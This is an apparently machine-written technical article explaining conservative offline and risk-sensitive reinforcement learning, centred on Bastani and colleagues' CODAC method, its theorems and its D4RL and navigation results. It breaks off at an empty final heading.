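# Osbert Bastani's work on conservative offline and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning: CODAC and SMODICE

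## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recordings of earlier behaviour, such as a robot's logs or patients' treatment histories, without trying anything new while it learns. Researchers use it where trial and error would be too expensive or could hurt someone. But a fixed set of recordings covers only some of the things the program could do, and ordinary learning methods can make serious errors about the rest.

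Two methods from the University of Pennsylvania address this difficulty. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, NeurIPS 2021) introduced CODAC, which learns a deliberately cautious estimate of how well or badly each action could turn out. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, ICML 2022) introduced SMODICE, which learns to imitate an expert from the situations the expert passes through.

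Osbert Bastani is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Pennsylvania, where he leads a group on trustworthy machine learning. Dinesh Jayaraman is an associate professor at Penn's GRASP robotics laboratory. Jason Yecheng Ma is the first author of both papers. He completed his doctorate under Bastani and Jayaraman in 2025 and is now chief scientist of Dyna Robotics, which he co-founded, according to the GRASP Laboratory's profile *Yecheng (Jason) Ma*.

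Bastani began in programming languages, working on proofs that safety-critical software behaves correctly. In an interview with Penn's computer science department, he asked how anyone could hope to verify that the neural network in a self-driving car detects every obstacle. He concedes in his *Research Statement* that nobody can guarantee this. He aims instead for a weaker guarantee that holds with a stated probability for each fallible component, and a way to combine these into a guarantee for the whole system. He presents offline learning in the statement as a way to learn from large datasets without dangerous interaction.

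### States, actions and returns

*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step a machine is in some state (for a robot, its position and the speed of its joints), takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

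Most methods compute the Q-function through the Bellman update, which builds the value of one step out of the values of the next:

Q(s, a) ← reward + γ × (average of Q over the policy's actions in the next state)

Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a junction, earns a reward of 1 and reaches a doorway. Under its current policy, it then goes straight half the time and waits half the time. Going straight has a value of 10 and waiting has a value of 6, so the average is 8, and the update sets the value of turning left to 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. After enough rounds of updates over every state and action, the values settle at the true Q-function. The method then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values and repeats the process. If the robot now always goes straight at the doorway, the value of turning left becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

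In the offline case, the method learns from a fixed dataset of such steps and collects no new ones during training. The behaviour policy that produced the dataset may be a mixture of several policies or people.

### Why the ordinary method fails offline

Suppose the doorway also has a side passage that no recorded robot ever entered. A neural network that approximates the Q-function still outputs a value for entering it. If that value is 20, the improved policy chooses the side passage, and the estimated value of turning left rises to 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Later updates then spread the error to the states before the junction.

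Sampling error alone can cause the same problem when samples are small. Suppose a state has three actions, A, B and C, each of which returns 0 or 20 with equal probability, so each is worth 10 on average. The dataset holds a thousand tries each of A and B, but only two of C. The averages for A and B will be close to 10, while the average for C will be 0 with probability one quarter, 10 with probability one half and 20 with probability one quarter. Each estimate is unbiased, but a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will take C when its average is 20 and avoid it when its average is 0. The highest of the three estimates is therefore about 12.7 on average, even though every action is worth 10.

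When the three actions are equally good, the only harm is a false forecast. If C instead gives a reward of 20 only 30% of the time, its expected reward is 6. There is still a 9% chance that both tries of C return 20, and the policy then commits to the worst action available. Ma and colleagues start from this problem in CODAC, noting that optimisation drifts towards actions with uncertain estimates, which are the actions to avoid where safety matters.

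Ordinary online reinforcement learning corrects the mistake during training. The policy takes C a few more times, gets zeros, and the estimate drops. Offline, the policy can't collect new data, and as Levine and colleagues explain, the errors build up with each round of updates. They reproduce an experiment with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online method, on recorded data from a simulated running robot. The return rose at first, then fell sharply as training continued. More data did not generally prevent the fall, so they distinguish it from ordinary overfitting.

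### Staying close, or marking down

One remedy keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour. Its extreme form is behaviour cloning, supervised learning that copies the recorded action in each recorded state and ignores rewards. Because cloning doesn't estimate values, it can't overestimate them. But a small error can lead the policy to a state missing from the dataset, where it errs again. If the cloned policy errs with probability ε per step over H steps, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If it can be trained on new data that gives the correct actions in the states it actually reaches, the bound grows only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error probability of 0.001, H²ε is 10 and Hε is 0.1.

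Less extreme methods still aim for high values while limiting how far the policy may stray from the behaviour policy. But if the recorded behaviour was poor, every policy close to it may be poor too.

The alternative is to lower the estimated value of out-of-distribution actions, meaning those that the dataset rarely or never contains in a given state, and let the policy go wherever the corrected values point. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known version, CQL. To the usual error of the Bellman update they add a penalty:

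α × (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions)

Minimising the sum pushes down the values of actions that the policy favours and pushes up those of actions in the data, with α setting the strength. In a problem small enough for a table with one entry per state and action, each entry becomes the ordinary Bellman value minus α × (π/β − 1), where π is the probability that the policy gives the action and β is the action's share of the recordings in that state.

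In the example above, C accounts for 2 of 2,002 recordings. If the policy always takes C, then π/β is 1,001, and with α = 0.02 the penalty is 20. C's lucky estimate falls from 20 to 0. The estimates for A and B, which the policy never takes, each rise by 0.02.

Because of that small rise, CQL underestimates the value of the policy but not of every action. Averaged over the policy's actions, the penalty is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy matches the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that, once α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the estimated value of the policy in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than the true one. They also prove that a large enough α widens the gap in estimated value between recorded actions and penalized ones, which draws the policy back towards the data. The proofs cover tables, linear models and some neural networks,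 but they left a rigorous analysis for deep networks to future work.

Their measurements support this. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, CQL's estimate was 43 below the policy's actual return. Training two Q-functions and using the lower estimate, a common safeguard, gave an estimate 3.7 million too high. A simpler penalty, which lowers the estimated values of the policy's actions without raising those of the recorded actions, gave an estimate 151 too low, so raising the recorded actions' values made the estimate much more accurate. CODAC applies CQL's penalty to the whole range of possible returns.

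### The D4RL datasets

The hopping robot comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tasks for comparing offline methods. Its most common tasks use three simulated bodies, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which earn reward by moving forward. "Random" data come from an untrained policy. "Medium" data are a million steps from a partially trained policy, and "medium-replay" data are all the data collected while training a policy to that level. "Medium-expert" data mix medium and expert behaviour in equal parts.

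Training uses only the recordings, but scoring a finished policy means running it. Fu and colleagues chose simulators because real-world trials are hard to standardise and estimates from old data were not reliable enough. On their scale 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. A selection of the scores in Kumar and colleagues shows both the failure and the remedies:

| Dataset | SAC (ordinary online method) | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
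|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 1.6 | 111.9 | 111.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 1.8 | 35.8 | 62.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 0.9 | 6.6 | 79.2 |
| Walker2d, random and expert mixed | 0.8 | 0.7 | 91.1 |

When trained on perfect demonstrations, SAC scores almost zero, while behavioural cloning, which simply copies the data, reproduces the demonstrated behaviour. Among these results, CQL has its largest lead over cloning on data that mixes good and useless behaviour, because cloning copies both.

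CQL has done less well in later tests. D4RL is still the default benchmark, but it depends on software that nobody maintains, so Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, regenerated many of its tasks and ran six methods on them. In a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, cloning averaged 78.4 and CQL 22.8. In mazes with a four-legged robot, cloning averaged 47.0 and CQL 31.9, though CQL won with a simple rolling ball, 76.5 to 58.3. On new walking and hopping data, the two scored within a point of each other. Each of those locomotion datasets represents one level of skill, so they leave out the mixtures on which CQL had done well. Some of CQL's failures also seem to come from bad settings, since it scored 0.3 on expert hammering data where cloning reached 131.5. Even so, a method that needs such careful tuning is awkward to use offline. Younis and colleagues report the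 best checkpoint of each run, and finding it requires trying out the policies, which is easy in a simulator but may be dangerous on a real machine.

### Two meanings of safety

"Safe" can mean that training involves no dangerous trial and error, or that the finished policy behaves safely in use. Offline learning delivers safe training by construction, because no machine moves while the policy learns. (Somebody still had to gather the data, and a dataset with crashes in it cost real crashes, unless it came from a simulator.)

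A policy learned from a fixed dataset is not necessarily safe to deploy, because it may reach states that the dataset does not cover. A policy with a high average return can also fail badly on rare runs. For example, a policy that earns 100 on ninety-nine runs and loses 1,000 on the hundredth averages 89, which is better than the average of a policy that always earns 85. For this reason, CODAC can optimise for the worst outcomes. CQL has a "safe policy improvement" theorem, but it guarantees only that, with high probability, average return will not fall more than a stated margin below that of the behaviour policy. This guarantee does not cover collisions if the reward does not account for them.

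*Certified Safety Curation* (2026), on guarantees for offline learning, still reports return separately from a cost for unsafe behaviour. On HalfCheetah, one variant of its method had a return of 2,795 and a cost of 454, while the version marked for deployment had a return of 1,866 and a cost of 1.

Bastani has also worked directly on safe deployment, using checks that run while the machine operates. His *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) pairs any learned policy with a backup policy designed only to keep the machine safe. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a backup that brakes to a halt works only if there is enough distance to the obstacle. Before each learned action, the system therefore predicts the next state and simulates the backup from there. If the backup can safely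 bring the machine to a state from which it can keep it safe indefinitely, the system takes the learned action. Otherwise, it uses the backup. This ensures that every step starts from a state in which the backup can keep the machine safe, and Bastani proves that the whole trajectory is safe.

The proof needs a model that predicts the machine's motion. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, allow random disturbances and obtain guarantees that hold with high probability, but they still assume that the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances are known. Such a model is rarely available when a machine is controlled from camera images. In a February 2024 Penn State talk, *Safe Visual Reinforcement Learning via Conformal Prediction*, Bastani proposed using a neural network instead to predict when a state may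 be unsafe. Because the network can be wrong, the guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses test cases with known answers to set how cautious the system must be to keep its error rate below a chosen level.

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those test cases, but changing the policy changes which states the machine visits. Bastani ended an October 2022 talk at PRECISE (2022), a Penn research centre, by describing ongoing work on preserving guarantees when that assumption fails.

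## CODAC: a cautious estimate of the whole range of returns

CQL makes a cautious estimate of only the average return, which can hide rare disasters. CODAC (Conservative Offline Distributional Actor-Critic) extends CQL's approach to make a cautious estimate of the full return distribution.

### From an average to a distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning replaces the single number Q(s, a) with the random return Z(s, a), whose average is Q(s, a). The return is random because the rewards, the next states and the policy's choices can vary. CODAC describes the return by its quantile function. For a fraction τ (tau) between 0 and 1, this function gives the smallest x such that the return is at most x with probability at least τ. At τ = 0.5 it gives the median, and its average over all τ is Q(s, a).

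The distributional Bellman update has the same form as the ordinary one, without the averaging:

Z(s, a) ← reward + γ × Z(next state, next action)

Suppose that, for the delivery robot at the doorway, going straight always returns 10 and waiting always returns 6. The ordinary update gave turning left a value of 8.2. The distributional update gives it a return of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 half the time and 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 the other half. The average is still 8.2, but the lower half of the quantiles are 6.4 and the upper half are 10.

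Repeated updates converge because each one brings any two estimates of the return distribution closer together. The Wasserstein distance measures the gap between two quantile functions, and for p = 2 it is their root-mean-square difference. Each update reduces the largest such distance over all states and actions to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, less than 1% of the initial error remains after 44 updates. Offline, however, the updates use the frequencies in the dataset, so they converge to a return distribution that can be badly wrong for actions that are rare in the data.

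### Lowering every quantile

To correct for this, Ma and colleagues add a penalty. In each round, they choose the distribution that minimises

α × average of [c₀(s, a) × quantile of Z(s, a)] + squared distance from the Bellman target

where the average runs over the recorded actions and all values of τ. The factor c₀ sets how much caution each action receives, and α is again the overall strength.

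With p = 2, each quantile can be solved for separately. If the Bellman target for a quantile is t, the new estimate q minimises αc₀q + (q − t)². The derivative, αc₀ + 2(q − t), is zero at

q = t − αc₀/2

Each update therefore lowers every quantile of an action's estimated return by the same amount, c(s, a) = αc₀/2, which is the paper's central lemma. The published proof covers every p above 1 and uses the calculus of variations because the unknown is a function.

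The shifts accumulate with each update. If c is 1 for every action and γ is 0.9, the first update lowers the estimates by 1. The second carries over 0.9 of that and subtracts another 1, for a total of 1.9. With further updates, the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

### The lower-bound theorem

The main theorem applies to a given policy in an environment with finitely many states and actions. It assumes the dataset contains every action in every recorded state and c₀ is positive everywhere. The true return distribution must be smooth, with a probability density of at least ζ (zeta) across the range of possible returns. The method must also be able to represent any smooth distribution, which rules out approximation by a neural network.

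Under these assumptions, if α is large enough, every estimated quantile is at or below the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, for all recorded states and all actions at once. Any weighted average of the quantiles, including the mean and CVaR (the average over the worst outcomes), is then conservative too.

The proof first limits the sampling error. With n recordings of an action, standard inequalities bound the gap between observed and true cumulative probabilities. The minimum density converts this into an error in the return, since an error of ε in probability can move a quantile by at most ε/ζ. The resulting bound is

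Δ(s, a) = (1/ζ) × √[(5|S|/n) × log(4|S||A|/δ)]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. If c is at least Δ everywhere, one penalised update applied to the true distribution gives a result that is no higher at any quantile. The update also preserves order, so a lower input gives a lower output. Repeating it can therefore only move the estimate further down, and it converges to a distribution below the true one.

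The density condition excludes many of the cases that matter for safety. The robot's return of either 6.4 or 10 violates it, because no return falls between them. The earlier policy with one disastrous run in a hundred also violates it.

Ma and colleagues also state that the bound is tight, with the true quantile at most (c − Δ)/(1 − γ) above the estimate, taking the largest value over all states and actions. The minus sign appears to be a mistake. If it were right, setting c = Δ would make an estimate from finite data exact. The argument that proves the lower bound gives c + Δ instead.

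### Widening the gap

A lower bound is of little use if it marks down good actions more than bad ones. Ma and colleagues therefore choose

c₀(s, a) = (μ − β)/β

This is CQL's ratio, where β is again the action's share of the recordings and μ is its probability under a comparison policy. Suppose one action makes up 90% of the recordings and another makes up 10%, while the comparison policy chooses each half the time. Then c₀ is about −0.44 for the common action and 4 for the rare one. With α = 1, each update raises the common action's estimated returns by about 0.22 and lowers the rare action's by 2.

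The gap-expansion theorem compares two averages of each quantile, one weighted by the recorded frequencies and the other by the comparison policy. For large enough α, the gap between them (the first minus the second) is at least as large in CODAC's estimates as in the true distributions. In the example, the average of c₀ is 0 under the recorded frequencies and 1.78 under the comparison policy, so each update widens the gap by 1.78 × α/2. The average of c₀ is higher under the comparison policy unless the two policies are identical, so a large enough α outweighs the sampling error and any differences carried over from earlier updates.

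The α required by the proof can be very large, because the proof allows for carried-over differences of four times the maximum return. If returns lie between 0 and 10, α must be at least 45 in this example, even without sampling error, and each update would then lower the rare action's estimated returns by 90. A smaller α may work, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

The two theorems are also mismatched, because the lower-bound theorem needs c₀ to be positive and here it is negative for the common action. A footnote in the paper suggests adding 1 − min c₀ to every value of c₀. This turns −0.44 and 4 into 1 and 5.44, so the estimates for both actions go down and the difference between them stays the same. Adding the same constant everywhere is equivalent to cutting every reward by a fixed amount, which doesn't change which action looks best in a task that never ends. But the practical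 algorithm uses the penalty without this fix, so the lower-bound theorem does not directly cover it.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The formula for Δ also shows how much data the guarantee needs. The figures below are an independent calculation from that formula and are not in the paper.

In a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and returns spanning a range of 10, the most favourable possible ζ is 0.1, because a density can't exceed 0.1 everywhere on that range. With 1,000 samples of each action in each state, Δ is about 6.35. The shifts accumulate tenfold, so the total is about 63.5, over six times the range of returns. Assuming the worst possible return would give a better bound without any data.

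Reducing the total shift to 1 takes about 4 million samples for each of the forty state-action pairs, or 160 million in all. With γ = 0.99, the value in CODAC's experiments, it takes a hundred times as many for the same range of returns. The theorem explains why the penalty works in principle, but practitioners can't use it to choose α.

Part of the waste comes from using one shift for all quantiles. Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the sampling error at a quantile grows as the density there falls. Errors are therefore largest in the tails. A uniform shift big enough for the tails is larger than the middle needs, while one that suits the middle leaves the tails too optimistic. Their alternative trains ten predictors and lowers each quantile in proportion to how much their predictions of it differ. It beat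 CODAC on a simulated inventory-management task after they tuned both methods, but that was their only test.

### The neural version

For robots, whose states and actions are continuous, CODAC uses neural networks. One, the actor, is the policy. Another, the critic, takes a state, an action and a value of τ, and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return.

At each training step, the algorithm draws 32 values of τ for the recorded action and 32 for the policy's next action, and compares the current quantiles with the Bellman targets. For τ = 0.1, for example, the loss penalizes a large overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so the prediction settles where about a tenth of the outcomes fall below it.

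The comparison policy is not fixed in advance. It favours the actions with the highest current estimates, with a bonus for spreading its choices. Working this out turns the penalty into

α × [log Σ exp(quantile of each action) − average quantile of the recorded action]

The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum; for two actions with values of 10 and 6, it is 10.02. As in CQL, minimising the penalty lowers the estimate for the action that looks best and raises the estimate for the recorded action. A robot with continuous actions has too many to list, so the algorithm estimates the sum from ten random actions and ten from the policy.

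To save computation, each step applies the log-sum-exp term at only one random τ. The action that looks best can differ from one τ to another, so the neural penalty, unlike the lemma's, does not shift all quantiles equally.

The algorithm can also learn α. It multiplies the bracketed difference by a scale ω, then raises α if the result exceeds a threshold and lowers it otherwise. The actor shifts towards actions with a high average over all quantiles, or over only the lowest ones to avoid bad outcomes.

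### Results on D4RL

Ma and colleagues used twelve ordinary D4RL datasets to test the version of CODAC that maximises average return. They averaged CODAC's scores over five training runs and took the scores for cloning and CQL from earlier work.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | CQL | CODAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 2.1 | 35.4 | 34.6 |
| Hopper, random | 9.8 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Walker2d, random | 1.6 | 7.0 | 18.7 |
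| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.1 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 29.0 | 58.0 | 70.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 6.6 | 79.2 | 82.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 38.4 | 46.2 | 44.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.8 | 48.6 | 100.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 11.3 | 26.7 | 33.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 35.8 | 62.4 | 70.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 111.0 | 112.0 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 6.4 | 98.7 | 106.0 |

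CODAC beats CQL on ten of the twelve datasets, with an average of 60.8 against 52.4. Half of that lead comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay. Some of the other leads are smaller than the standard deviation across CODAC's own runs, which was 19.4 on HalfCheetah medium-expert and 17.6 on Walker2d medium-replay.

High scores on Hopper are also hard to interpret. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained a pessimistic method on Hopper data with the rewards set to zero, randomised or reversed. The policies often still did well, sometimes better than with the true rewards. Recordings end early when the hopper falls, so a policy that stays within the data tends to stay upright whatever the rewards are. They saw the same effect with CQL and several other methods. They did not test CODAC, but its penalty also favours recorded behaviour,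 so this effect may explain part of its Hopper scores.

It is also unclear whether penalising the whole distribution helps when only the average matters. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) describes a factory-scheduling method with a quantile critic and a CQL-style penalty on the mean. Replacing that penalty with CODAC's made the schedules slightly worse, with an average gap 1.59% larger at the best setting. The experiment changed only the penalty and did not reproduce CODAC in full.

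On D4RL, CODAC scores roughly as well as IQL, a standard baseline from 2021, and far below the best newer methods. CODAC averages 73.9 without the random datasets. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 73.2 for IQL and 92.8 for its own method, whose policy can represent several distinct ways of acting in the same state. In *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026), IQL averages 76.9, or 84.1 with that paper's addition. The comparison is rough because CODAC's scores come from older versions of the datasets.

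### Do the theorems hold in practice?

Ma and colleagues checked the lower bound by comparing the critic's predictions with returns measured in the simulator. These were the averages for Walker2d:

| Dataset | CODAC predicted | CODAC measured | CQL predicted | CQL measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55.7 | 240.2 | 53.0 | 247.2 |
| Medium-replay | 97.6 | 127.1 | −45.2 | 124.5 |
| Medium-expert | 39.7 | 370.0 | 116.4 | 369.7 |

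CODAC's predictions are all conservative, as intended, but they are poor forecasts and rank the three policies in reverse order of measured return.

The penalty itself clearly matters. Without it, the score on Hopper medium-expert falls from 111.9 to 25.8, and on Walker2d medium-expert from 111.3 to 5.9. HalfCheetah medium-expert falls from 93.6 to 12.1. (The main results give CODAC only 70.4 on that dataset. With so much variation between runs, a good run could explain the difference.)

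The test of gap expansion is weaker. Ma and colleagues sampled 32,000 combinations of state, action and quantile per dataset, and found a larger gap with the penalty than without it in over 90% of them. But they used the unpenalised critic in place of the true return distribution. That critic probably overestimates the returns of the actions its own policy chooses, which would make its gap too small and the test easy to pass.

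### Choosing settings without trials

Ma and colleagues chose CODAC's settings by running the trained policies in the environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid. This is the main practical objection to CODAC, and they concede it. Learning α automatically doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose ω and the threshold. Their search range for ordinary D4RL has 24 combinations of these two settings and two others, and the best combination varied between datasets.

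In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025), Jackson, Berdica and colleagues found that many papers tune this way without saying how much, so their scores often aren't comparable. They propose that researchers fix the range of settings in advance for all datasets and report the score as a function of the number of trial episodes used to choose among those settings.

CODAC's sensitivity to its settings matters especially for anyone who can't run trials. In *RAMAC*, Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2026) reran CODAC with its published settings on a version of D4RL with random penalties. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, its average raw return was −0.12, compared with 917 for their own method. A return so close to zero looks more like failed training than a fair measure of what CODAC can do, but a practitioner without a simulator could easily run into the same failure.

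One way to choose a policy from data alone is to use the critic's values. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), on controlling how long buses wait at stops, ranks candidate policies by the critic's average value at the end of training. This would be risky for CODAC because a stronger penalty lowers the critic's values, so picking the highest would tend to favour the least cautious settings. The Walker2d predictions show how misleading the values can be, although those predictions are for policies trained on different datasets.

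Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more promising approach called TOReL. It learns several models of the environment from the dataset, runs each candidate policy inside them and picks the one with the highest median return. Its predictions correlated strongly with real returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks, but a user with only a dataset can't check whether their task is one where the predictions hold up. On four datasets, a method that tuned by online trials needed 5,000 to 36,000 extra steps in the environment to match TOReL. Fellows and colleagues applied TOReL to four other methods but not to CODAC.

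Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) took a different approach in a related setting, where the machine does interact with the world while it learns. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced CAP, which learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict both rewards and the costs of unsafe behaviour. CAP adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. They proved that in finite environments, if the penalty is large enough, any policy that stays within the cost limit under these inflated predictions also does so in reality, with high probability.

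That penalty also proved too large in practice, sometimes ruling out every policy. CAP therefore adjusts it after each episode, raising it if the real cost exceeded the limit and lowering it if the cost was below the limit. An offline method can't do this, because no one can measure the policy's real cost until it is deployed.

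## Optimising for bad outcomes: CODAC's risk-sensitive objectives

Because CODAC estimates every quantile of the return, its policy can maximise any weighted average of them. More weight on the low quantiles makes the policy more cautious.

### Weighted averages of quantiles

Suppose a policy has ten equally likely returns: −40, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Equal weights give the mean, which is 3. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) spreads the weight equally over the worst outcomes and ignores the rest. At the 10% level it is −40, at the 20% level it is (−40 + 2)/2 = −19, and at the 100% level it is the mean again. A policy that always returns 2 has a lower mean but a far better CVaR at 10%. In general,

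weighted average = ∫ g(τ) × (quantile at τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

The mean has g = 1 throughout. CVaR at level ξ (xi) has g = 1/ξ up to ξ and 0 above it.

Ma and colleagues also tried two measures that change the level τ before looking up the quantile. The Wang measure, which comes from insurance pricing, shifts every level along the normal curve. With a shift of −0.75, the median becomes the 23% quantile. In the example, the worst outcome then gets about 30% of the weight and the best about 2%, for a result of −7.6. Cumulative probability weighting (CPW), which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people treat gambles, replaces τ with τᵏ/(τᵏ + (1 − τ)ᵏ)^(1/k). It distorts both ends of the distribution, so it isn't consistently cautious. (Ma and colleagues print both formulas as if they were the weights g. But the Wang formula would then give the best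 outcomes the most weight, so they only make sense as changes of level.)

### Chance and ignorance

CVaR accounts for the spread of returns that would remain even with unlimited data, but not for uncertainty caused by having too little data. Suppose, as before, that the dataset holds only two tries of action C, and both returned 20. The learned return is then 20 at every quantile, so its CVaR is also 20, and a policy that maximises CVaR will pick C as readily as one that maximises the mean. CODAC relies on its quantile penalty to lower the estimated returns of such actions.

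The penalty can't replace CVaR either. If thousands of recorded runs took a shortcut and one in a hundred crashed, the shortcut gets little or no penalty because it is common in the data. Only an objective based on the low quantiles will give the crashes extra weight.

### Two navigation tests

Ma and colleagues built two tasks to test this. In PointMass, a dot moves across a unit square to a goal near one corner. Each step costs its distance from the goal plus 0.1. Inside a disc that covers the middle of the square, each step also carries a 10% chance of a penalty of 50. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot has to get past a similar disc. (The appendix describes Ant's penalty in two ways, as 50 with probability 0.1 and as 90 with probability 0.05.)

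The data came from training an online agent, distributional SAC, to maximise its mean return, with no special care to avoid risk. Ma and colleagues trained each offline method with five random seeds and ran 100 test episodes per seed. They compared CODAC-CVaR, which maximises CVaR at the 10% level, with CODAC-mean, which maximises the mean. They also ran CQL and ORAAC, an earlier risk-averse offline method by Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021). ORAAC imitates the recorded actions and adds a small correction to improve CVaR. Violations are the total number of time steps spent inside the disc over 100 episodes.

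| Method | PointMass mean | PointMass worst 10% | PointMass violations | Ant mean | Ant worst 10% | Ant violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online agent | −7.69 | −49.9 | 94 | −866.1 | −1,422.7 | 2,247 |
| CODAC-CVaR | −6.05 | −14.73 | 0 | −456.0 | −686.6 | 347.8 |
| CODAC-mean | −8.60 | −51.96 | 108.3 | −432.7 | −847.1 | 936.0 |
| ORAAC | −10.67 | −64.12 | 138.7 | −788.1 | −1,247.2 | 1,196 |
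| CQL | −7.51 | −43.44 | 93.4 | −967.8 | −1,887.3 | 1,854.3 |

On PointMass, CODAC-CVaR never entered the disc, although Ma and colleagues note that the data contain no examples of this behaviour. ORAAC performed worst, which they attribute to its imitation of the data, since the data include many poor attempts from early in training.

But CODAC-CVaR also had the best mean in the table, even though CODAC-mean is the version that tries to maximise the mean. By a rough calculation from the rules of the task, each step inside the disc carries an average penalty of 5, so 108.3 violations in 100 episodes lowered CODAC-mean's return by about 5.4 per episode. CODAC-CVaR's longer routes lowered its return by only about 2.9 per episode. From the far corner, the straight route spends five steps in the disc, for an expected penalty of 25, while going round the edge of the square lowers the return by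 only about 7. A policy that maximised the mean would therefore avoid the disc on such routes too, so the PointMass results can't show whether CODAC-CVaR did better because it was risk-averse or because it was better optimised.

Ma and colleagues attribute the good mean of CODAC-CVaR to its good worst-case performance. They suggest that CQL's mean is poor because the mean is very sensitive to rare outcomes, some of which may be missing from the data. That is plausible, and it would make CVaR useful even to someone who only cares about the average. Caution usually lowers typical performance, and CODAC-CVaR did have a lower median than CODAC-mean, at −4.89 compared with −4.05. The Wang version behaved much like CODAC-CVaR, with a mean of −6.01 and 7 violations, while the CPW version had 103 violations.

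Ant is a better test of risk aversion. CODAC-mean had a slightly better mean there, though the difference is smaller than the variation between seeds, and CODAC-CVaR had far fewer violations. The objective discourages entering the disc but doesn't forbid it, and CODAC-CVaR still spent about 3.5 steps per episode there.

These tests are less informative about CODAC's conservative penalty. Ma and colleagues set its scale ω to 0.01 and its threshold to 10, so the strength α falls during training unless the gap it multiplies exceeds 1,000. Returns on PointMass are far smaller than that, so the penalty probably faded.

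### Random penalties on D4RL

The second set of tests uses the D4RL robots with random penalties for risky movement. HalfCheetah has a 10% chance of losing 70 at each step on which it exceeds a speed limit. Hopper and Walker2d have a 10% chance of losing 50 and 30 respectively when they lean too far. These are the average returns over the worst 10% of episodes:

| Dataset | CODAC-CVaR | CODAC-mean | ORAAC | CQL |
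|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | −27.7 | −41.6 | 91.3 | −15.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 238.5 | 149.2 | 118.9 | 12.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 151.3 | 123.2 | 99.7 | −206.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 976.4 | 952.5 | 767.6 | 693.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,449.6 | 1,457.6 | 524.9 | −21.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 986.4 | 1,024.0 | 767.4 | 886.0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 902.3 | 1,158.8 | 663.0 | 1,343.8 |
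| Walker2d, medium-replay | 261.4 | 106.4 | −69.6 | −64.0 |
| Walker2d, expert | 1,889.4 | 2,035.4 | 108.9 | 1,868.2 |

CODAC-CVaR is trained to maximise CVaR, but its CVaR is higher than CODAC-mean's on only five of the nine datasets. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. On Walker2d medium, for example, the standard deviations are 492 and 357. Each trained policy ran for only ten episodes, so its worst 10% is a single episode.

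Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. The mean and CVaR are probably correlated on these tasks, since a robot that walks steadily does well on both. CVaR estimates are also noisy, which can make training unstable. Of the 32 values of τ that CODAC draws at each step, only about three on average fall below 0.1 and count towards CVaR.

A better worst-10% return doesn't always mean fewer risky steps. Ma and colleagues counted risky steps for one trained policy per method. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, CODAC-CVaR broke the speed limit on 11% of steps, compared with 54% for CODAC-mean. On Walker2d medium-replay, CODAC-CVaR leaned too far on 15% of steps, compared with 9% for CODAC-mean, even though CODAC-CVaR had the better worst-10% return in the table.

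### Which worst cases?

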